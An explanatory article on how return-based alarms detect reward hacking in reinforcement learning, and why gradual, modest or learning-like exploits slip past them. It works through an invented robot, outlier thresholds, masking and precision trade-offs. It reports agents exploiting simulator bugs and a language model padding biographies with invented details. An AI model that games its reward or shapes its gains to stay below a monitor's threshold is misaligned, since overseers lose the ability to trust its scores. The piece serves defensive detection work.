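# Reward exploits that return alarms miss: slow gains, plausible scores and apparent skill

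## Episode returns, reward exploits and what a return alarm looks for

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment (a game, a physics simulation, a real machine) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely next time. This is convenient because the designer can score the task without specifying how to do it. But it also causes problems, because the agent gets better at raising the score, and the score never matches the task exactly.

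An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In CartPole, a beginner's exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, an episode runs from the reset until the pole falls, the cart goes out of bounds or 500 steps pass. The return is the total reward from one episode. Theorists often discount it, so that later rewards count for less, but the figure in a training log is usually the plain sum, as a reply in the Ray software library's forum thread *Meaning of episode_reward_mean* explains. An alarm that monitors the logged figure therefore uses the plain sum too.

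An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Most policies and most environments involve some chance, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. A tutorial from walkinglabs gives the example of a CartPole policy that scores 480 in one episode and 200 in the next. People therefore judge a policy by its average return over many episodes. The policy also changes during training, and engineers save copies of it, called checkpoints. Running a checkpoint for a batch of episodes gives an estimate of the agent's average return at that stage.

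### When the score and the task come apart

The designer of a walking robot wants a gait that would carry a real machine across a real floor. A simulator can compute forward speed at every step, so the agent trains on forward speed as a proxy reward. The designer's actual goal is the true reward.

Researchers usually can't observe the true reward during training. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) counts avoiding the expense and physical risks of real robots as a major advantage of training in simulation. Researchers can partly check the true reward afterwards. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), walking policies trained entirely inside a learned simulator were then tested in a separate physics model, where a policy from the pilot run fell in 10% of its episodes. Such falls don't prove an exploit, since the learned simulator may just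 have been inaccurate, but detecting them required a second simulator.

A reward exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the true one. The literature mostly calls this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and "reward tampering" among the synonyms and near-synonyms. The training algorithm does not distinguish a bug from the rest of the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its own reward code. To the agent, the overflow is just part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy.

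*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. It calls a proxy reward hackable if some policy B has a higher expected return than another policy A under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. The paper's example is a household robot that can clean three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. If the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If it cleans only the attic, it scores 1 on both. A training run that moves from the first policy to the second therefore shows an improvement in proxy return while the value of the work to the owner halves.

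They also proved that this is nearly unavoidable. If the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, the only safe proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that give every policy the same score. But the proof concerns what could happen somewhere among all possible policies, so it doesn't establish whether the particular policy an engineer has just trained exploits the proxy.

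*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) comes closer to a test for whether reward hacking has occurred. Its definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. With ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

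For someone building an alarm, this standard misses too much. A robot might walk better than its base policy and also gain a few points from a simulator bug. By the base-policy standard, this isn't hacking, but the robot's engineer would surely want to know about the bug before the gait comes to depend on it. The looser definition of an exploit covers this case because it doesn't require the true reward to fall.

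### Why people watch the return

One reason to base an alarm on episode return is that the training log already includes it, so the alarm needs no new instrumentation. Stable-Baselines3's *Logger*, the documentation page for the software library's training log, lists the mean training return, averaged over 100 episodes by default, and a separate mean return for evaluation runs.

The success rate is sometimes a better measure than the return. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, from the documentation of another training library, recommends it as the truest measure of task performance and warns that the return is not very informative when reward arrives only at the end of an episode. But someone has to define success and program a flag for it, and a task like "run forward as fast as you can" has no obvious flag. For such tasks, the return is often the only measure available.

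The other reason is that some exploits produce scores that no policy could reach by doing the task as intended. HalfCheetah is a standard simulated task in which a two-dimensional cheetah earns reward for running fast. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, let an automatic procedure tune the training settings, and some agents learned to turn stumbles and flips into cartwheels. They chained the cartwheels together and built up so much speed that the simulation became unstable and broke. The top cartwheeling agents averaged around 50,000, compared with around 10,000 for agents with an ordinary running gait in these experiments.

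*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed simulated creatures instead of training them, describes an older case. One experimenter scored jumping by how far a creature's lowest block got from the ground, and some creatures scored nearly ten times better. They were tall poles with a heavy head, and instead of jumping they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air. The high scores were a sign that something was wrong, but somebody still had to watch the creatures to learn what they were doing.

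### The alarm and its two errors

The simplest return alarm needs a baseline, which is the set of returns that count as normal, and a threshold, which is how far a return must be from the baseline before the alarm fires.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) includes a return alarm among its six detectors. The alarm flags any score that falls below the first quartile or above the third by more than three times the distance between them. It targets agents that exploit bugs in their environment, using what the paper calls "impossible performance scores" as the sign.

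Such a rule can miss an exploit, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging honest behaviour. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes by hand so that Shihab and colleagues could count both kinds of error. For exploits of environment bugs, recall was about 0.80, so about one exploit in five went unflagged. Precision was about 0.75, so about one flag in four was a false alarm.

The miss rate may be too low, because it counts only the exploits that the experts recognised. If the experts also missed an exploit, it was counted as honest play, and the detector was scored as correct for not flagging it.

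The consequences of each error depend on the project. When training a robot to walk, for example, a false alarm means someone spends an afternoon watching videos of a robot that walks well, while a miss lets training continue and build on the exploit, perhaps until the robot is tried outside simulation. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, by amounts that depend on how noisy the returns are.

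### An invented robot

The following example and its figures are invented to make that noise easier to reason about. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for forward speed, but its simulator has a flaw in how it handles foot contact. When a foot strikes the ground at a certain angle, the simulator pushes back harder than any real floor would, and the robot gains speed.

The task resembles Ant, a standard benchmark that *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) describes as a four-legged robot learning to walk with as much forward progress as possible. The flaw also has a precedent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a soft-robot simulator that took coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps so coarse that the lowest cells could sink into the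 ground before the simulator registered a collision. The physics engine corrected this by pushing the cells upward, and the creatures used the free energy to vibrate and move quickly across the floor. Such bugs are common enough that Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a section on hidden simulator bugs in a chapter on common failures.

Calculating the fastest speed a robot could reach without an exploit may not be enough to tell whether it is using one. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ties top speed to the robot's weight, motor strength and leg length, all of which an engineer can look up. But it also warns that a simulation may overestimate the effective motor strength or the friction of the ground. A speed that looks slightly too high could therefore come from a bug, or from friction set too high, without any exploit.

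The engineers save 200 checkpoints and run each one for 100 episodes. Honest returns average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the typical distance of one episode's return from the average. A checkpoint's mean return varies much less because lucky and unlucky episodes largely cancel. Its typical distance from the long-run average is called the standard error. If the episodes are independent, this is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes, or 100/√100 = 10. A checkpoint mean of 1,040 is therefore rather unusual, even though a return of 1,040 from a single episode is ordinary.

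For now, the honest average stays at 1,000 at every checkpoint. This is unrealistic, since training is meant to raise it, but it simplifies the early calculations because any lasting rise in average return must come from the flaw. Later calculations include honest learning.

### How an exploit stays quiet

The cartwheeling cheetah was easy to notice because its returns were absurdly high, but an exploit can also produce plausible returns. Amodei and colleagues saw this limit in a related safeguard, capping the reward an agent can collect. A cap blocks rare strategies with enormous rewards, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. That robot collects the same reward it would in a spotless office, so an alarm for abnormally high returns would miss it too.

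The gain may be small. Suppose the foot-contact flaw adds 40 points to an episode that would otherwise have scored 1,000. If honest returns follow a bell curve, an honest robot beats 1,040 in about a third of its episodes, so this episode would not stand out on its own. A modest exploit is one whose returns stay within the range that honest play could reach.

The gain may also come slowly. Suppose the flaw adds 200 points whenever the robot triggers it, but the robot initially does so in only one episode out of a hundred. The expected mean of the batch rises by 2, against a standard error of 10. If the robot then triggers the flaw slightly more often at each checkpoint until it does so in every episode, its average return reaches 1,200 without any checkpoint looking very different from the one before it. Gradual exploits, meaning those whose frequency or size grows over many checkpoints,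 seem to be the most common kind. Shihab and colleagues classed 67% of the emergence patterns they saw as gradual and 24% as sudden.

A gain from a reward exploit can also look like learning, since an agent's return should rise during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives a clear example from a language model trained to write biographies, with a reward that had three components, including detail and correctness. After training without a monitor, the model's overall score looked high, but detail had risen from 0.30 to 0.96 while correctness had fallen from 0.23 to 0.11, because the model had started padding its text with exact dates, institutions and invented examples.

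Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which reduces many different behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same score. The robot's return could rise from 1,000 to 1,200 because of a better gait, the flaw, or a mixture of the two, and the log would show the same number in each case.

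## What makes returns look suspicious, and compared with what

A batch of 100 episodes has a mean return, a highest score and a spread, and earlier checkpoints show how these have changed during training. An exploit can disturb any of these, but so can training without an exploit, so the reliability of each sign depends on the baseline used for comparison.

### Scores the task doesn't allow

The strongest sign of an exploit is a return higher than any policy could earn by doing the task as intended. An engineer has to work out that limit to recognise such a return. For a running task, the limit is the top speed multiplied by the length of the episode.

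Suppose the invented robot's episodes last 1,000 steps and its reward at each step is its forward speed in metres per second. Its usual return of 1,000 then means an average speed of 1 m/s. While a foot is on the ground, the leg can drive the body forward only as fast as it sweeps backward underneath. If the leg is 0.2 m long and the hip motor turns at no more than 8 radians per second, the sweep reaches at most 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 m/s. The ceiling on the return is therefore 1.6 × 1,000 = 1,600. (A knee would raise this somewhat, and a standing start would lower it a little.)

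Such a ceiling takes perhaps an hour to work out from the motor's datasheet and, if the arithmetic is right, hardly ever raises a false alarm. But it misses the foot-contact flaw, since a robot that uses the flaw in every episode still averages only 1,200. The engineer can catch more by applying the same limit to each step. If the floor throws the robot forward at 3 m/s for 20 steps, the return rises by only 40 points, but all 20 steps break the 1.6 m/s limit.

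The limit has to come from the physics, not just the scoring scale. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case in which evolution searched for ways to stop a landing aircraft with a hook and cable, and low forces on the plane and pilot earned a high score. Some solutions produced forces so large that the calculation overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score. The scoring rules allow a perfect score, but stopping a plane of mass m and speed v within a distance d takes an average force of mv²/2d, so a force of zero is impossible.

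A large return isn't suspicious in itself. In HumanoidStandup, a standard task in which a simulated person gets up off the floor, rewards can run into the millions, probably because nobody tuned the scale (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*).

When the physics is too complicated to work out by hand, an engineer can measure a limit instead. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, bases its speed limits on how fast an unrestricted agent with the same body runs. This was 2.62 m/s for the four-legged Ant and 0.74 m/s for a one-legged hopper. The same measurement could serve as a ceiling in an alarm. However, the unrestricted agent may have exploited the simulator too, and if so, the ceiling is too high.

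### Jumps, clusters and spread

A jump in average return between checkpoints is suspicious because many exploits either work or don't. Once the agent finds one, training reinforces it, and the average return may climb within a checkpoint or two. Shihab and colleagues' reward-tampering detector uses the largest change in reward and the number of unusually large changes as features, alongside the mean, variance, skew and trend.

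Genuine skills can appear just as suddenly. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), simulated robot arms learned to stack cubes over several rounds of training. In all three training runs, the success rate rose from 0–2.5% after the first round to 97.5–100% after the second, so a rule that flags sudden jumps would have flagged every run.

A second cluster of high scores appears when an exploit depends on conditions that only some episodes meet. The Atari game Q\*bert has such a bug. If the player completes the first level in a certain sequence, the game doesn't advance, the platforms blink and the score climbs rapidly. An agent in *Back to Basics* (2018) found the bug but couldn't always trigger it, and 22 of its 30 evaluation runs ended with a low score. The mean was 263,242, with a spread of 433,050. If the low runs scored about 13,000, as another algorithm's agent did, the other eight must have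 averaged about 950,000. A histogram would have shown that no episode scored near the mean.

The robot's histogram would be less helpful. Its flaw adds 200 points to returns that already have a standard deviation of 100, and two equal bell curves show separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. When half the episodes use the flaw, the engineer therefore sees one broad hump. The standard deviation rises to √(100² + 0.5 × 0.5 × 200²) ≈ 141, but it falls back to 100 once every episode uses the flaw, so the engineer can notice the wider spread only while some episodes use the flaw and others don't.

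Other exploits shrink the spread of returns. The cleaning robot with its eyes closed collects the same reward in every office, however dirty. Skill also shrinks the spread, because a good runner stops falling over. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a trained HalfCheetah policy had a mean return of 9,668 over five episodes, with a spread of 90, less than 1% of the mean. A collapse in spread is therefore more worrying when the average is still mediocre.

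Faults in score-keeping can produce several of these signs without any exploit. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an emulator that subtracts a million points whenever the score reaches a million. One agent played the game Asterix almost perfectly, but its score kept returning to zero, so its final scores were almost random. An alarm would have been justified, although the cause was the faulty score counter.

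When the reward has several parts, the engineer can also check which part supplied the gain. In CRAX's task of walking under a low ceiling, the reward at each step is forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. An agent that stands still collects nearly as much as one that walks at 1 m/s and falls halfway through. If a rise in return comes almost entirely from the bonus for staying upright, the agent may have learned to stand still, or it may have learned not to fall, which is a good thing to learn first. Logging the parts separately takes little work, but it can't help with the invented robot, whose reward has only one part.

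### Controllers, published scores and earlier checkpoints

All these signs except the physical ceiling need a baseline of actual behaviour. One option is a hand-written controller, such as a fixed trotting gait, or a human operating the robot. People can inspect a script line by line, so they can be fairly sure it wasn't written to exploit anything. Running it in the simulator also shows roughly what return ordinary competence gets.

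A learned policy should outscore the script even without an exploit. If the script scores 800, a robot that scores 1,000 beats it at every checkpoint whether or not it uses an exploit. The script's score shows roughly what to expect from a robot that can walk, but not the most such a robot could earn. The comparison is most useful on tasks where people already perform close to the best possible score. The effort it takes depends on the body. A person can drive a simulated car fairly easily but would struggle to control a dozen leg motors by hand.

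Published scores are an easier basis for comparison. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* treats its return of 9,668 as normal partly because the paper that introduced its training algorithm reports about 10,000 on HalfCheetah. This comparison would expose a return of 50,000, but not an exploit worth a few hundred points. A published score also may not transfer to another team's code. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on HalfCheetah with the same network size and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

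The agent's own earlier checkpoints avoid this problem because they share its code, settings and random seed, and the engineers have already saved them. Comparing returns with those of earlier checkpoints makes sudden changes easy to see, but real improvement also sets off false alarms, and a baseline that is updated during training hides a slow rise. If the exploit began before the first checkpoint in the baseline, it counts as normal.

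### How far honest runs differ

Training the agent several times, changing only the random seed, gives a baseline that doesn't depend on one run's history. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory actions. Small early differences change what data the agent collects and therefore what it learns next, so the runs diverge.

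*GzDRL* (2026) shows how much of the variation in returns can come from the seed. Five runs of a hovering task with the same seed gave identical policies at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean, even though all checkpoints were tested on the same fixed episodes.

The variation is much worse on some tasks. Henderson and colleagues trained ten HalfCheetah agents with identical settings and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they came from the same distribution (p = 0.0016). *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported the same thing, and mentions that several known codebases include tools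 for searching for the best seed. Runs with the best seeds would make a poor baseline, because they hide the variation the alarm has to allow for.

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) separates variation between training runs from variation between episodes of the same run. It uses five simulated control tasks chosen for their unusually high variance, so the figures below are worse than typical. The last two columns are standard deviations, calculated from the variances the paper reports for ten runs of ten episodes each.

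| Task | Mean return | Between runs | Between episodes of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 769 | 283 | 44 |
| Hopper | 176 | 99 | 21 |
| Finger turn | 279 | 235 | 379 |
| Acrobot | 122 | 76 | 106 |
| Reacher | 678 | 188 | 420 |

Running more test episodes reduces only the last column's contribution. Bjorck and colleagues calculated that going from 10 to 100 episodes would improve the overall result's precision by at most 20%, even on Reacher, where episodes vary most.

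For the invented robot, suppose that honest runs settle at different averages, with a standard deviation of 70 around 1,000. This is the same 7% as in the hovering task. The engineer trains five honest runs and compares a new run's 100-episode mean with their average. The variance of the difference is

(70² + 100²/100) × (1 + 1/5) = 6,000,

and its standard deviation is about 77. The 70² comes from the seeds, the 100²/100 from the limited number of episodes, and the 1/5 from having only five runs in the baseline. A 40-point exploit is four times the standard error within a single run, but against other seeds it is about half a standard deviation and practically invisible. Even the full 200-point exploit is only 2.6 standard deviations out. Testing each run for 10,000 episodes instead of 100 would barely change this.

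Training more seeds doesn't narrow the range much either, though it makes the estimate of that range more reliable. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the average result extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave similar results by chance, and the next 17 gave different ones. An alarm based on those three would have treated honest runs as exploits. These intervals are also a poor baseline because they describe uncertainty about the average of many runs, so they keep shrinking as seeds are added. An alarm checks one new run, which can fall as far from the average as any other honest run.

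Making training steadier does help. The walker in the table had a standard deviation of 350 over a larger set of 40 runs, mostly because some runs never learned to walk. The task's maximum is 1,000, so an alarm set two standard deviations above the mean, at 1,469, could never fire. After three changes to the training method, the mean rose to 964 and the standard deviation fell to 6. An engineer who can't change the method can leave out the failed runs, since they give no information about how well a robot scores when it walks without exploiting the reward. Leaving out unusually high runs is riskier, because one of them may be the exploit.

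How much results vary between runs depends on the task and the stage of training. On tasks where agents learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found small variances between seeds, equivalent to standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points in success rate. In *Reverse to Advance*, three runs on inserting a rod had success rates of 70 to 80% after the second round and 95 to 97.5% by the end. Comparing checkpoints from the same stage of training is therefore safer than comparing every checkpoint with the final result.

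Real robots add another source of noise, because the same checkpoint may score differently on another day. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which trained a low-cost arm by imitation, two seeds of one method scored 6 and 0 out of 10 with 100 demonstrations. With 200, they scored 3 and 7, and the policy that scored 7 got 2 when retested six days later. Ten trials per policy are far too few to reveal a modest exploit.

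The main drawback of the seed baseline is the computing time it needs. One CRAX run on a simple arm task takes 13 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, so five runs take about an hour, but a project whose single run takes a week may not have the computing time for four more. Somebody also has to check that the baseline runs don't exploit the reward themselves, because a foot-contact flaw that every run exploits becomes part of the baseline. If only some runs exploit it, they may start at different times. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the onset of reward hacking in language models learning to code varied substantially between repeated runs, so a run that looks clean halfway through may still start exploiting the reward later.

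### Comparing reward with a learned expectation

An engineer can also train a model to predict how much reward the agent normally collects before reaching a given state. This could expose an exploit that leaves the episode's total looking ordinary. For example, if a robot usually has 500 points after 500 steps, a sudden gain of 40 after one odd footfall is large for a single step, even though it is small for the episode.

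Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an early detector on this idea. Reinforcement learning usually predicts future reward from the current state. Their method estimates past reward, using a running total that they call the reverse return:

new total = latest reward + γ × previous total.

Here γ is 1 in most states and 0 where the count should restart. The detector learns the distribution of this total for each state. It then calculates the probability of an anomaly as the share of the distribution that lies more than a chosen distance from the observed total. A larger distance produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

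Their first test used a simulated microdrone that moves between four locations, one of them a charger. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move uses 1%, and the "reward" is the energy used since the last charge. The drone flew normally for 10,000 steps. For the next 10,000, an engine fault drained an extra 2% with probability one half at every step. The reported probability of an anomaly became high after the fault began. It also became high in a separate test where the drone switched from flying mostly anticlockwise to mostly clockwise.

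Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target, using a neural network instead of the lookup table. After 10,000 clean steps, the reward dropped by 1, 5 or 10 with probability one half at each step. The detector responded again, but it reported probabilities above 0.8, apparently even before the fault, because the arm's random movements made its normal totals vary so much. They acknowledged that this increases the chance of a false alarm.

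These faults were much larger than a modest exploit. The drone normally uses about 1.1% of its battery per step, so the engine fault nearly doubled its consumption. The arm's policy had an average return of −4, and even the mildest fault would subtract another 25 points over a standard 50-step episode. The researchers also injected the faults into the rewards of a fixed policy, so the tests don't show whether the method catches an agent that learns an exploit. Zhang and colleagues wrote that simple heuristics would outperform the method in these tests. Its advantage was that it needs less memory, because the drone stores only one running total instead of a full log.

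For the walking robot, a learned expectation would need clean training episodes and retraining as the gait changed. If the training episodes contained the flaw, the expectation would include the extra reward. An expectation trained only on an old gait might flag a legitimate new one because the robot now passes through unfamiliar states.

Later work has mostly kept the fixed agent and improved the comparison. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 trusted episodes per task, though 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah. Their test gives more weight to moments in an episode when the reward is usually steady. On a pendulum-balancing task, the weighted tests detected increases in the penalty for effort every time, usually within a few episodes, while an alarm based on the mean return detected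 nothing even when the researchers tripled the penalty. The method was designed to detect drops in reward but can be adapted to detect rises. In one case, it detected a shortened pendulum from drops at a few steady moments even though the total return had gone up.

Other detectors use the agent's observations instead of its reward. The DEXTER detector in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extracts features from these observations over time and scores how unusual they are. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat more complicated detectors with about one six-hundredth of the computation, using just two statistics: an episode's mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data. For language models, Wang and colleagues describe a method that looks for outliers in a model's internal representations.

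*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors found corrupted observations and abrupt regime changes with high accuracy. They had much more trouble detecting changes in how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Those changes are the closest match to a floor that pushes back too hard when a foot lands at the wrong angle.

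## Setting the threshold: missed exploits against false alarms

Once an engineer has a baseline, the simplest way to set a threshold is to borrow one of the rules that statisticians use to find outliers. Three are common:

- mean + 3 × standard deviation
- median + 3 × MAD
- Q₃ + 3 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the returns, and the distance between them is the interquartile range. MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To compute it, the engineer measures how far each return lies from the median and takes the median of those distances:

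MAD = 1.4826 × median(|xᵢ − median(x)|).

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation when returns follow a bell curve. The invented robot's honest returns average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, so the first two rules both set its threshold at 1,300. Without the factor, the threshold would be 1,202 and would produce about sixteen times as many false alarms.

The quartile rule, which Shihab and colleagues use in their return alarm, puts the threshold at 1,472. It would flag fewer than one honest episode in 800,000, but it would miss 39% of episodes in which an exploit adds 500 points.

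### A baseline that contains the exploit

The first rule remains common among researchers, according to a 2013 article quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), even though outliers distort both the mean and the standard deviation. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length. Four are close to 6.3, and the fifth is misrecorded as 63.1. The error raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41, so the bad value lies only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean and a cutoff of 2.5 misses it, an effect statisticians call masking. The median is still 6.28 and the MAD 0.044, which puts the same value more than 1,200 MADs from the median.

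A larger error would also have gone undetected. Among n values, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their mean, a limit of 1.79 for five values and 2.85 for ten. An engineer who runs a checkpoint for ten episodes and applies the three-standard-deviation rule to those same ten will therefore never get an alarm, even for the cartwheeling cheetah.

Several outliers lower the limit further, as Chamness and Traylor (2016) showed in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*. Suppose a share p of a large baseline uses an exploit, and each use adds the same gain, which is so large that other variation hardly matters. Each exploited episode then lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. At p = 10% this is exactly 3, so the rule stops working once a tenth of the baseline uses the exploit, however large the gain.

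The robot's returns vary more than that, so a few exploited episodes still cross the threshold. The table gives the threshold under each rule when none, 10% or 30% of the baseline episodes contain a 500-point exploit. The percentage in brackets is the share of exploited episodes that the alarm would flag.

| Rule | Clean baseline | 10% exploited | 30% exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 1,300 (98%) | 1,591 (18%) | 1,900 (0%) |
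| Median + 3 MAD | 1,300 (98%) | 1,357 (92%) | 1,608 (14%) |
| Q₃ + 3 interquartile ranges | 1,472 (61%) | 1,564 (26%) | 2,723 (0%) |

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, could push an estimate arbitrarily far off. Rousseeuw and Hubert give it as 0% for the mean and standard deviation in large samples, 25% for the interquartile range and about 50% for the median and MAD. But an estimate can become useless well below its breakdown value. With 30% of the baseline exploited, the MAD rule still misses six exploited episodes in seven.

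Robust statistics also can't correct for a flaw that every baseline episode exploits, because the affected episodes aren't outliers. If the foot-contact flaw adds 50 points to every episode, the median rises to 1,050 and the threshold to 1,350.

Robust rules are probably more useful when the baseline includes honest failures. Suppose the robot falls over in a tenth of its baseline episodes, scoring around 200 each time. The mean drops to 920, but the standard deviation rises to 260, so the first rule puts the threshold at 1,700. That is above the robot's physical ceiling of 1,600, which makes the alarm redundant. The MAD rule sets the threshold at about 1,330.

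Another option is to test for several outliers at once. *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a procedure that removes the most extreme value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this up to a chosen number of times. In its example of 54 values, the first value removed has a score of 3.12 against a critical value of 3.16, so a test for a single outlier finds none. The third has a score of 3.18 against 3.14, so the procedure declares all three to be outliers. NIST warns that the test assumes roughly bell-shaped data and may otherwise be triggered by the shape of the data instead of by outliers. Returns from a robot that sometimes falls would cause this problem.

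Masking also occurs when language models, rather than formulas, look for exploits. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had language models look for exploits in groups of transcripts from coding agents. The models identified the type of exploit more accurately when 90% of the transcripts in a group were honest than when 25% were.

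The safest way to avoid masking is to calculate the threshold from episodes that people have checked, and to keep the episodes being tested out of the calculation.

### What a threshold costs on the robot

Suppose the robot's baseline contains no exploits. The 200 checkpoints contain 20,000 episodes in all. The table compares thresholds of 1,300 and 1,200, assuming that an exploit adds a fixed amount to returns that otherwise vary as before.

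| Points gained by the exploit | Flagged at 1,300 | Flagged at 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.135% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 200 | 16% | 50% |
| 500 | 98% | 99.9% |

If all 20,000 episodes are honest, a threshold of 1,300 produces about 27 false alarms. Lowering it to 1,200 raises the number to about 455. The lower threshold flags half of the episodes with the 200-point exploit but still misses 93% of those with the 50-point one. The 500-point exploit was already easy to catch, so lowering the threshold barely improves its detection.

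An alarm can catch a recurring exploit without flagging every episode that contains it. If 400 of the 20,000 episodes contain the 50-point exploit, a threshold of 1,300 flags two or three of them along with 26 honest episodes. A threshold of 1,200 flags 27 exploited episodes and 446 honest ones. The reviewer therefore watches about 18 episodes for each exploited one at the lower threshold and about 12 at the higher. The higher threshold is more efficient, provided the reviewer can recognise the flaw from two or three examples.

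### Summarising the two errors

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off at every threshold by plotting the share of exploited episodes that the alarm flags against the share of honest episodes that it flags. For the 50-point exploit, the alarm flags 0.6% of exploited episodes and 0.135% of honest ones at one threshold, and 7% and 2.3% at another. An alarm that flags episodes at random produces a diagonal line, and a good alarm produces a curve that rises steeply at the left.

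The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for the random alarm and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen exploited episode scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For the robot, it is 0.64 with the 50-point exploit, 0.92 with the 200-point exploit and above 0.999 with the 500-point exploit.

At a threshold of 1,300, the alarm misses five out of six episodes with the 200-point exploit, despite its high AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC covers every threshold, including those that few teams could use because they flag half of all honest episodes. The catch rate at a false alarm rate the team can handle is more informative.

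Recall is the share of exploited episodes that the alarm flags, and precision is the share of flagged episodes that contain an exploit. Either can be high while the other is low. When Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Deshpande and colleagues tested, judged transcripts one at a time, it had perfect precision but extremely low recall because it flagged so few of them.

Precision also depends on how common exploits are. Suppose 2% of checkpoints are exploited, and an alarm flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Of 1,000 checkpoints, 20 are exploited and the alarm flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 16 of its 65 alarms, about one in four, are real. In general,

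precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of checkpoints that are exploited, r is the recall and f is the share of honest checkpoints that the alarm flags.

Catching all 20 exploited checkpoints would raise the precision only from 25% to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 62%. Axelsson made the same point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*: attacks are so rare that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector is. A lecture from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* adds that people may disable or ignore a system that raises false alarms too often.

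Precision measured on a benchmark may not carry over to a training run. In Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark, 268 of the 517 transcripts contain an exploit, a much larger share than an engineer would hope to find in a training run.

### A test on games and simulated robots

Shihab and colleagues measured both errors on agents in 15 environments, including five Atari games and four physics tasks such as HalfCheetah and Ant. Their system combines six detectors by weighted vote:

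- one compares the proxy reward with the true reward as a ratio;
- one checks whether the proxy and true rewards still rise and fall together;
- one looks for unusual patterns in the rewards within an episode;
- one is the return alarm with the quartile rule;
- one looks for unusual sequences of actions;
- one checks whether anything has altered the reward code or its output.

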